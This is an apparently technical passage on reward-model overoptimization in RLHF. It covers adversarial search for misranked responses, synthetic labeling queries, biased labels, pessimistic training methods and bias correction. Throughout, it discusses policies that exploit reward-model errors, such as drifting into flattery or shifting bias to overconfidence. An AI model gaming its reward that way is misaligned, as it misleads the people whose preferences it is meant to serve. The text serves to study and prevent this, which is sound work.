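Rounds change many things about a response at once. To learn how people value a single attribute, a developer can write two versions of the same response that differ only in that attribute. In the flattery example, an ordinary pair provides 0.0005 units of information about the flattery weight. A pair of versions that differ by one unit of flattery provides about 0.2, so 25 such pairs provide as much information about that weight as the original 10,000.

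1. Have a language model rewrite a response twice, once with more of the attribute and once with less. If only one version is a rewrite, labelers may react to the style of the rewriting.
2. Produce several strengths, up to the level that the policy reaches, to check whether the effect stays proportional.
3. Compute z for each pair and check how much of it lies outside the intended direction.
4. Show labelers the two versions in random order.

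An edit can be useful even if it changes more than the target feature. Suppose each edit adds 1 unit of flattery and accidentally adds 0.3 units of thoroughness. The existing data already identifies the thoroughness weight well, so the fitted model can subtract its effect. If the edit instead adds 0.3 units of warmth, which the data has never varied, the labels determine only the flattery weight plus 0.3 times the warmth weight. Adding a second kind of edit, with a different ratio of flattery to warmth, makes it possible to estimate the two weights separately.

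A z close to zero means either that the edit was too weak or that the features don't capture the attribute. In the second case, more pairs will not help until the developer changes the feature extractor.

Attribute-based edits also require someone to name the attribute first. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, tried using such edits to expose errors in a reward model. This found errors on rejected responses but did poorly on preferred ones. The researchers blame this on the edits not being tailored to the reward model being tested.

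### Searching for responses that the reward model scores wrongly

Their alternative, called REFORM, uses the reward model to guide the search, so nobody has to guess an attribute.

1. Prepare one policy that follows the human preferences and another that follows them in reverse.
2. To find good responses with low scores, let the first policy write a response token by token. At each step, consider only its most probable tokens and favor one that lowers the reward, while keeping the text fluent.
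3. To find bad responses with high scores, let the second policy write, and favor tokens that raise the reward.
4. Keep a new response only if the reward model ranks it wrongly against the original response on the other side of the pair.
5. Add these pairs to the training data in the corrected order and retrain the reward model.

Pathmanathan and Huang applied this to 7-billion-parameter reward models on two safety datasets, with 42,537 and 75,077 training pairs. They searched only from the 5% of pairs with the lowest training loss, reasoning that these influence the reward model most. Retraining made the models more robust on average across padding, repetition, misspelling and capitalization, but slightly less robust to capitalization alone. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. With 512 test pairs per dataset, both drops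 are within sampling noise. Gemini rated policies trained with the new models about as good as before or slightly less harmful.

The labels are the weak point of this method. REFORM assumes that the first policy's responses are good, even after the search has steered that policy toward text that the reward model scores low. If a low score was correct, training on the "correction" introduces an error into the reward model. The paper suggests human labels as an optional improvement, but they are nearly necessary for a developer who wants to reduce extrapolation risk.

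A search has gone wrong if the responses become unreadable or all rely on the same trick. If those responses have low uncertainty scores s, the errors do not come from a shortage of data, and biased labels or missing features are more likely causes.

### Synthesizing behavior before any policy produces it

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, worked on simulated agents that move through an environment. Their method, ReQueST, first learns a model of how the environment behaves. It then constructs imaginary sequences of behavior, asks a user to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral, refits the reward model and repeats. It looks for four kinds of sequence:

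- those on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most;
- those with the highest predicted reward, which may expose false positives;
- those with the lowest predicted reward, which add examples of unsafe behavior;
- those least like anything already labeled.

In a navigation task, the agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. It started in the corner far from the trap during training and near the trap in the test. Two baselines collected labels from real behavior, one by following the current reward model and the other by moving at random. Neither learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time in the test. ReQueST's reward model recognized every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one. The researchers designed the task to produce this contrast, so the result shows that following the policy can miss a danger entirely, but not how often this happens.

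ReQueST can also balance how informative its queries are against how realistic they are. Ignoring realism was essential in the navigation task, while strictly realistic sequences worked best in a car-racing game. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people would struggle to interpret unrealistic images, but the experiments did not test this because simulated users supplied all the labels.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma et al., 2022) later tested the method with real people. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring a 3D arena to train the environment model, while labeling took only 10 hours. One contractor drew curves rating each moment, first for 500 random sequences and then for 200 that the reward model scored especially high or low. The resulting agent collected two of three apples on average, and its training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls off the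 edge than standard reinforcement learning. Most of the remaining falls happened while contractors were exploring.

For text, the most demanding part is already done, because a language model can write hypothetical responses on request. A developer can ask for styles that a policy might drift into, or sample widely and keep the responses with the highest s or the highest learned reward. The method fails if labelers can't decide between the responses, or if the trained policy moves in a direction that none of the responses covered.

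### Following the policy or guessing where it will go

Repeated collection provides labels for outputs the policy actually produces, but the policy may have learned a fault by then. In the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, policies that continued from the previous round's version never recovered from early overoptimization. Their average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model had new data. Restarting from the original policy avoided this, but it discarded whatever the policy had learned well, and it doesn't undo harm to people who used the faulty policy in the meantime.

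Collecting comparisons in advance avoids the delay, but the developer must predict which ones will be needed. A developer who suspects eight bad habits can collect 100 edited pairs for each and still learn nothing about a ninth. Kim and colleagues construct a design that can be computed before training and needs only two rounds, regardless of what the starting policy covers. But it assumes that the features are known and that there is a way to obtain the responses it specifies. For a real language model, finding text with a required feature vector is most of the difficulty.

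It makes sense to cover known faults in advance and use frequent, short rounds of comparisons for unknown ones. A policy that has moved only a little since the last round is easier to correct, and its responses are easier to judge.

### When the labels are unreliable or biased

New kinds of response are often harder to judge than familiar ones, and Ye and colleagues note that labelers make mistakes when they lack time, attention or care.

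Even random mistakes distort the reward if they are more common on new pairs. Suppose labelers pick the wrong side 20% of the time on edited pairs but judge ordinary ones carefully. A true reward gap of 1 then looks like a gap of 0.57, so the learned reward gives the new attribute too little weight relative to the old ones. As with biased labels, collecting more of these labels makes the estimate more precise but does not correct it.

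Agreement between labelers is an imperfect guide to either problem. If each labeler independently chooses response a with probability p, two labelers agree with probability 1 − 2p(1 − p). This is 50% for a true tie and 82% when labelers choose one response 90% of the time. Low agreement may therefore mean only that the pairs are close, which is often what the developer wanted. Labelers may also agree often because they all believed the same confidently stated error.

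Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper, analyzes what happens when feedback is biased on a small subset of prompts. The result rests on these assumptions:

- Prompts arrive at random, and a share α of them is "hard".
- There are two possible worlds, whose true rewards differ only on the hard prompts. Using the policy for the wrong world costs γ on average.
- Labels on other prompts are coin tosses. On hard prompts they lean one way by ε, so a lean of 0.1 means a 60:40 split.
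- The learner sees n prompts and decides which of them to send for labeling.

Whatever the learner does, its expected loss in the worse of the two worlds is then at least

(γ/4) · exp(−nακ), with κ = 4ε · artanh(2ε).

The exponent measures how much evidence the learner can collect about which world it is in, and only hard prompts provide that evidence. If 1% of prompts are hard and ε is 0.1, the bound falls from 11% of γ after 1,000 prompts to less than 0.01% after 10,000. The paper's subtitle, "Why the Gap Always Wins", therefore overstates the theorem.

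Being able to recognize hard prompts makes the problem much easier. In the same example, a majority vote over about 115 labels on hard prompts cuts the expected loss to a tenth of γ. Gaikwad counts this as 11,500 queries, because that many prompts must arrive to yield 115 hard ones. A developer who can write hard prompts doesn't have to wait for them. If a detector catches only half the hard prompts, twice as many prompts must arrive. Gaikwad suggests building one from disagreement between two reward models or from large errors on carefully checked labels, but the paper describes only planned experiments and contains no results.

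The setup also contains a mistake. It says labels favor the truly better response with probability ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other. But the better response also changes between the worlds, so the two reversals cancel and the labels have the same distribution in both. No number of labels could then distinguish the worlds, even with a perfect detector. The positive result requires labels that favor the better response more than half the time in both worlds. If the labels favor the worse response, the developer needs another source of judgment, such as experts or fact-checking.

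### A worked collection round

Suppose the policy in the flattery example is now 3 units more flattering than the starting policy and otherwise unchanged. The fitted flattery weight is 0.2, so the predicted gain is 0.6, with a standard error of 1.3. Unknown to the developer, the true weight is −0.5, so the true reward has fallen by 1.5. The developer decides to collect labels until the standard error of the predicted gain falls below 0.3.

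Before choosing any training pairs, the developer draws 300 prompts at random for a test set. The current policy and the starting policy each generate one response to every prompt. Experts with plenty of time label these pairs, which are never used for training.

The developer makes two kinds of training pair from other prompts. Half compare a response from the current policy with one from the starting policy, 3 units apart in flattery. The other half compare edited versions of the same response, 1 unit apart. These edited pairs show whether flattery itself causes the preference and whether its effect grows in proportion to the amount of flattery.

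The developer can run a pilot in which two ordinary labelers and one expert label each of 100 pairs. The developer then checks whether the ordinary labelers agree with each other as often as they do on familiar pairs with similar win rates and, more importantly, whether their choices match the expert's. With the true weight of −0.5, experts choose the more flattering response in about 28 of the 100 pairs. If one ordinary labeler per pair chooses it in 48, the difference is about three standard errors, and the developer should pay for expert labels or rewrite the instructions.

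After each batch of 50 labels, the developer refits the weights and recomputes the variance V = mᵀI⁻¹m, where m is the policy's average shift from the starting policy.

| New labels | Standard error of the policy's gain, √V |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.34 |
| 50 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.33 |
| 150 | 0.27 |

Collection stops at 150 labels. Reaching the same precision with ordinary pairs would take about 236,000 more. The stopping rule depends on the variance rather than the estimated gain, because stopping as soon as the estimated gain is high enough would favor estimates that are high by chance. A real policy usually shifts along several poorly identified directions at once, so a round of collection for one is likely to need hundreds or thousands of labels.

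The refitted reward model can be checked against the comparisons reserved for testing. The old model predicted that the current policy would win 65% of them, but experts prefer it in only about 18%. The refitted model should predict close to 18%. Given the noise in both numbers, a difference of more than about 9 points would point to a missing feature or a reward that isn't linear in flattery. More labels of the same kind would not fix either problem.

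The developer then trains a new policy from the starting one and recomputes m and V. If √V is below 0.3, the developer needs no more training pairs, only a new test set of the new policy's responses. If √V is higher, the policy has moved in another direction that the data covers poorly, and the next round should target that one. The developer can still use the old test set to check that the flattery problem hasn't come back.

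## How to train a policy when some directions stay uncertain

Developers can rarely afford labels for every direction in which a policy might move, and they often have to train before the next round of comparisons arrives. They can still keep the policy from relying on rewards that the data barely supports, mainly through pessimism, which scores responses by a low estimate of their reward. A developer who knows that the reward model is wrong along a particular direction can also correct the model along that direction alone.

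### Scoring a policy by its lowest plausible reward

Zhu and colleagues give the standard algorithm. Let m again be the average feature vector of a policy's responses minus that of the reference responses.

1. Fit the weights θ̂. Then keep every θ that explains the comparisons almost as well, meaning that (θ − θ̂)ᵀ I (θ − θ̂) ≤ k² for some chosen k.
2. For each policy, find the lowest gain θ·m that any of these weights would give it.
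3. Choose the policy whose lowest gain is highest.

(The original uses Σ_data plus a ridge in place of I, which for near ties mostly changes the scale of k.)

The second step needs no search. Write θ as θ̂ + e, so the gain is θ̂·m + e·m. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, e·m cannot fall below −√(eᵀIe) · √(mᵀI⁻¹m), and the first of these square roots is at most k. The lowest plausible gain is therefore

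θ̂·m − k √(mᵀI⁻¹m).

The remaining square root is the standard error of the estimated gain, so the algorithm subtracts k standard errors from that gain. Suppose one response has an estimated reward of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.02, and another has 1.5 with a standard error of 2. Ordinary training favors the second. With k = 1, the two score 0.28 and −0.5, so pessimistic training favors the first.

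If these estimates are all anyone knows, the second response has a 73% probability of being the better one. Pessimism helps because training favors overestimated responses. In the two-feature example, the true weights are 0.5 and 1, and their estimates have standard errors of 0.02 and 2. Suppose the policy can move one unit in either direction along only one feature.

| Standard errors subtracted (k) | Datasets in which the policy moves along the second feature | Datasets in which it moves the wrong way | Average true gain |
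|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 23% | 0.46 |
| 1 | 27% | 4% | 0.55 |
| 2 | 4.5% | 0.3% | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.3% | About 0.01% | 0.50 |

Some caution works better than none here because the first feature offers a safe gain. With more caution, the policy almost always gets only that safe gain and misses the larger one.

If the true weights are in the set, the chosen policy's true gain is at least its lowest plausible gain, which is at least as high as any other policy's lowest plausible gain. For any policy, the lowest plausible gain is at most two penalties below the true gain. The chosen policy is therefore guaranteed to lose at most 2k√(mᵀI⁻¹m) against any competitor, where m belongs to the competitor, so only the competitor needs good coverage for the bound to be small. In the four-response problem, where a greedy policy keeps losing true reward however much data arrives, the pessimistic policy's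 loss shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the general guarantee by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) expresses the coverage requirement with probabilities. For a single prompt, the coefficient is the sum of π(y)²/π_data(y) over all responses y, where π(y) is the policy's probability of y and π_data(y) is its share of the data. If a good response makes up half the data and a bad one a millionth, the coefficient is 2 for a policy that always gives the good response and a million for one that always gives the bad one. A pessimistic method needs a small coefficient only for the good policy, while guarantees for ordinary training depend on the largest coefficient of any policy.

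### Penalizing the policy's average shift

Zhu and colleagues warn that their algorithm may not be directly usable when the reward model is a neural network, and Barla and colleagues say that penalties of this kind offer little practical guidance for modern language models. However, Zhang and colleagues had already applied one to 7-billion-parameter models in 2024 by treating only the last layer as uncertain. Their method, AdvPO, looks for the last-layer weights that give the current policy the lowest average reward relative to a set of reference responses, and trains the policy against those weights. With M as their data matrix, g as the policy's average features minus the references' and φ as the features of one response, that response's reward falls by

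k φᵀM⁻¹g / √(gᵀM⁻¹g).

The penalty is large when a response goes further in a direction where the policy has already moved and there is little data. A response that moves back toward the references gains reward.

Many other methods are more cautious than AdvPO because they subtract each response's uncertainty from its score. Suppose half the policy's responses lie one unit above the reference in the second feature and half lie one unit below. Each has a standard error of 2, so a per-response penalty lowers all their scores. But any error in the feature's weight that overrates one half underrates the other by the same amount. The average shift from the reference is zero, so AdvPO subtracts nothing from the policy's average reward.

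Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on human preferences and had GPT-4 and human labelers compare the resulting policies. Some of the comparisons were ties.

| AdvPO against | Dialogue: wins and losses | Summaries: wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 31% and 20% | 75% and 18% |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5% and 25% | 55% and 39% |
| The same uncertainty, subtracted per response | 36% and 24.5% | 67% and 30% |
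| Ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models | 43% and 30.5% | 77% and 20% |
| Ensemble of three 7-billion-parameter models | 29% and 22% | 60% and 33% |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5% and 30.5% | 74% and 17% |

On summarization, AdvPO's lead over PPO shrank from 57 points to 16 when PPO also used the reference responses. Good references therefore seem to account for much of AdvPO's gain on that task. The summary references were high quality, while the dialogue references varied in quality.

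AdvPO needs the reward model's training data. A developer who has that data can replace M with the information matrix, which does not make unidentified directions look well identified.

### Making the reward model itself pessimistic

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang et al., 2025) builds caution into the reward model before policy training starts. Its method, PET, repeats four steps.

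1. Draw 64 responses to each prompt from the starting policy and keep the one with the highest reward.
2. Compute how far its reward exceeds that of a reference response.
3. Add β times the reward model's loss on the human comparisons.
4. Adjust the reward model to lower this total.

The model learns to lower its scores for the responses it currently scores highly, except where the comparisons support those scores. The linear case shows why this targets poorly identified directions. Hold the selected responses fixed and move the weights by e from their best fit. The gain changes by e·m and the loss rises by about ½eᵀIe, so the best trade-off is e = −I⁻¹m/β. This lowers the gain by mᵀI⁻¹m/β, which is its variance divided by β. With β = 1, the two responses from the first example would score 0.30 and −2.5. PET thus penalizes variance without computing the matrix, and it can also adjust the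 features.

Xu and colleagues tested PET on summaries with 1-billion-parameter models. Another language model judged how often the policy's summary beat a human one.

| Reward model used for PPO | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (KL 9.2) | 7.2% (KL 192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (KL 11.6) | 40.8% (KL 114.0) |

Without a KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward collapsed, while training on the pessimistic reward worked well even far from the starting policy. This is surprising, since the best of 64 responses has a KL of only about 3 from that policy. But PET's best result was only 0.6 points above ordinary training with a KL penalty, so this test does not show that PET produces better summaries. The benefit was clearer in best-of-n sampling, where the win rate rose from 32.0% to 39.2% with 64 samples. It was also clearer in writing positive movie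 reviews, where the average probability of positive sentiment was 98.3% with PET versus 91.8% for PPO with a KL penalty.

### Discounting updates that a small change could reverse

SignCert-PO, the 2026 method by Ono and colleagues, works without the comparison data. The policy writes a group of responses to each prompt. Each response's advantage A is its reward minus the group's average, and training makes the response more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. The method asks how far the last-layer weights must move to reverse that sign. If h is the response's feature vector and h̄ the group average, moving the weights by a distance ε changes A by at most ε‖h − h̄‖. The sign is therefore safe up to a distance of

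Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖.

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. It sets ε so that a chosen share of the responses in every batch has Δ below ε, which makes their multipliers negative and reverses their updates. This reversal isn't always pessimistic, because it can make a below-average response more likely. For example, if a response has an advantage of −0.1 and lies one unit from the group average, its Δ is 0.1, and an ε of 0.3 changes its advantage to +0.2.

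SignCert-PO uses a sphere of possible weights around the fitted ones, so it doesn't account for how well the data identified each direction. In the two-feature example, the fitted weights are 0.52 and −1. Suppose one response is one unit above the group average in the first feature, and another is one unit below it in the second. Their advantages are 0.52 and 1, and their values of Δ are the same because each response is one unit from the average. SignCert-PO therefore treats the second advantage as more reliable, although it is only half a standard error from zero, while the first is 26 standard errors from zero. A developer who has the comparison data can instead divide |A| by the advantage's standard error rather than by ‖h − h̄‖.

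Despite this weakness, the method did well in tests that used a stronger model in place of human judgment. The table shows how often each policy beat a human-written reference.

| Task and model | Starting policy | No added caution | Ensemble of three | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 58.1% | 66.0% |
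| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO was best in five of the six settings. In the other, BSPO, which changes how the reward model is trained, reached 78.3%. SignCert-PO's gains were largest where ordinary training went badly, and they shrank as the reward model was trained on more comparisons. Some baselines had only one run. SignCert-PO also needed a KL penalty, because when the penalty was very weak, true reward collapsed with or without SignCert-PO.

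Some evidence for using a sphere comes from Ono and colleagues, who found that Δ also predicted whether the sign would stay the same when the whole reward model was changed, with a rank correlation of 0.72. But these changes were random too, so the result doesn't show that Δ identifies the directions the data left uncertain.

### Using an ensemble conservatively

Developers commonly get the low estimate from an ensemble by taking the lowest of its members' scores or by subtracting a multiple of the scores' variance from their average. Ono and colleagues used the second method with three reward models whose combined size matched that of one large model. The ensemble did worse than training without added caution on all four summary tasks and better on both instruction tasks. Using larger reward models in the ensemble did not help on summaries with Pythia 1B. In tests by Zhang and colleagues,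 an ensemble of three full-sized reward models did worse than AdvPO with one.

Barla and colleagues got better results by combining policies. They split the training comparisons into parts, trained a policy on each part with a variant of direct preference optimization, and favored responses that had a reasonably high probability under every policy. On a public benchmark, the combined policy beat its starting model in 76.1% of comparisons for an 8-billion-parameter Llama and 87.2% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral. The better of two other methods for limiting overoptimization scored 70.7% and 82.8%.

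Two or three ensemble members were enough, and adding more made two of the models worse. A linear reward model helps explain why. Each of L members is fitted to only 1/L of the data, so its standard error is √L times that of a model fitted to all of it. On average, the lowest of the L estimates is therefore below the truth by 0.8 full-data standard errors for two members, 1.5 for three, 2.6 for five and 4.9 for ten. Adding members makes the estimate both more pessimistic and noisier. Using an ensemble doesn't help when all the members share an error, as in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues.

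### Correcting a direction that is known to be wrong

Pessimism discounts the reward along a direction because the data there is thin. A developer who has examples of a specific fault can remove that fault from the reward. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) does this by editing the reward model's last layer.

1. Collect pairs in which one response is good and the other contains a known fault, such as missing caveats or invented authority.
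2. Keep the pairs in which the reward model prefers the faulty response.
3. For each kind of fault, average the faulty response's features minus the good one's. This gives a direction.
4. Subtract α times the part of the last-layer weights that lies along these directions.

At α = 1 the reward no longer depends on the chosen directions, and above 1 it penalizes them. The best values of α for eight reward models were between 1.1 and 2.5. The edit raised the share of correct choices on the targeted faults by 21.1 points on average, 13.7 points more than the better of two fine-tuning methods. According to the paper's text, performance on other faults improved for all eight models, but the detailed results show declines of 0.4 to 1.9 points for three of them.

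The researchers did not train any policy on the edited models. This matters because an averaged difference can include features other than the fault. For example, if the flattering responses in the examples are also warmer, the edit removes warmth as well, whether or not people value it.

A simpler correction subtracts a penalty for one measurable attribute, usually length. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the rest of a policy's behavior. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with length penalties of 0, 4 and 8 units of reward per 100 tokens, using four random seeds for each.

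| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Probability that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and sycophancy showed no statistically significant change. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that the pressure to exploit one attribute moves to another. A plausible explanation is that hedges take up words, so shorter answers are often more confident. Trivia accuracy may also have fallen simply because a short answer leaves less room to work out the facts.

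They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can reliably detect the problem, even if the evaluator knows the true reward. In their construction, the learned reward is the sum of three features, but only the third has real value. If the starting policy's features are normally distributed with covariance Σ and the KL penalty has weight β, removing the first feature from the reward changes the best policy's average second feature by −Σ₁₂/β and its true reward by −Σ₁₃/β. Removal therefore lowers true reward if the first and third features are positively correlated in the starting policy's responses. These correlations can differ even when the test responses are identical.

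A developer therefore has to optimize a policy with and without the correction and compare the two policies' responses. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using best-of-n sampling or a short training run from at least two starting policies, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as true quality. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough to show that a correction had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere.

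### What caution costs

Pessimism makes a policy avoid unfamiliar responses, even good ones. If the true second weight in the earlier table were 5 instead of 1, the average true gain would fall from 4.9 without pessimism to 4.5 with k = 1 and 3.2 with k = 2. Similarly, when Xu and colleagues added a KL penalty to an already pessimistic reward, the win rate fell from 40.8% to 36.0%.

Theory is of little help in choosing k. If the errors are normally distributed, a set that contains the true weights with 95% probability needs a k of about 2.4 for two features but about 65 for 4,096. A penalty of 65 standard errors would rule out nearly every change to the policy, so developers have to use a smaller k and tune it against some measure of true quality. Ono and colleagues tuned every method on the win rate given by their stand-in judge, but a developer without such a judge needs new human labels.

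Pessimism also doesn't protect against biased labels or missing features, because the standard error does not reflect them. Nor does it add information about what people want, so the second weight still has a standard error of 2 after cautious training. The policy now avoids that direction, so if the next round of comparisons uses its responses, those comparisons will contain even less information about it. Zhu and colleagues point out that active data collection should instead compare responses whose feature difference the data covers poorly. One solution is to release the cautious policy and train a second, less cautious one only to write responses for labelers.

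### When to collect data, be cautious or stop early

Collecting more labels is better than pessimism whenever an affordable number of them would make the standard error small compared with the predicted gain. In the example with true weights of 0.5 and 1, pessimism raised the average true gain from 0.46 to 0.55 at best. Labeling a hundred near-tied pairs that differ by one unit in the second feature would raise it to about 1.00 without any pessimism.

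Pessimism makes sense while those labels are being collected, or when they can't be obtained because only a few specialists can judge the responses. It also helps when the policy moves slightly along so many uncertain directions that labeling each one would cost too much. A developer who has the comparisons should base the penalty on the information matrix. SignCert-PO is a reasonable substitute for a developer who has a third-party reward model but not its training data.

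Stopping training early is the fallback when the reward model may have errors that the standard error doesn't measure, but it also ends progress along well-identified directions. In one of Ono and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training reached its highest true reward at a KL of about 100, and that peak was still lower than SignCert-PO's final true reward.

The decision to stop training has to rely on evidence from outside the reward model, because the learned reward keeps rising during overoptimization. Barla and colleagues found that choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out comparisons gave a worse policy than the best one available. Human comparisons of each checkpoint with the starting policy are more reliable. With 400 labels per checkpoint, a fall in the win rate from 60% to 50% is nearly three standard errors, which is enough to justify going back to the earlier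 checkpoint.
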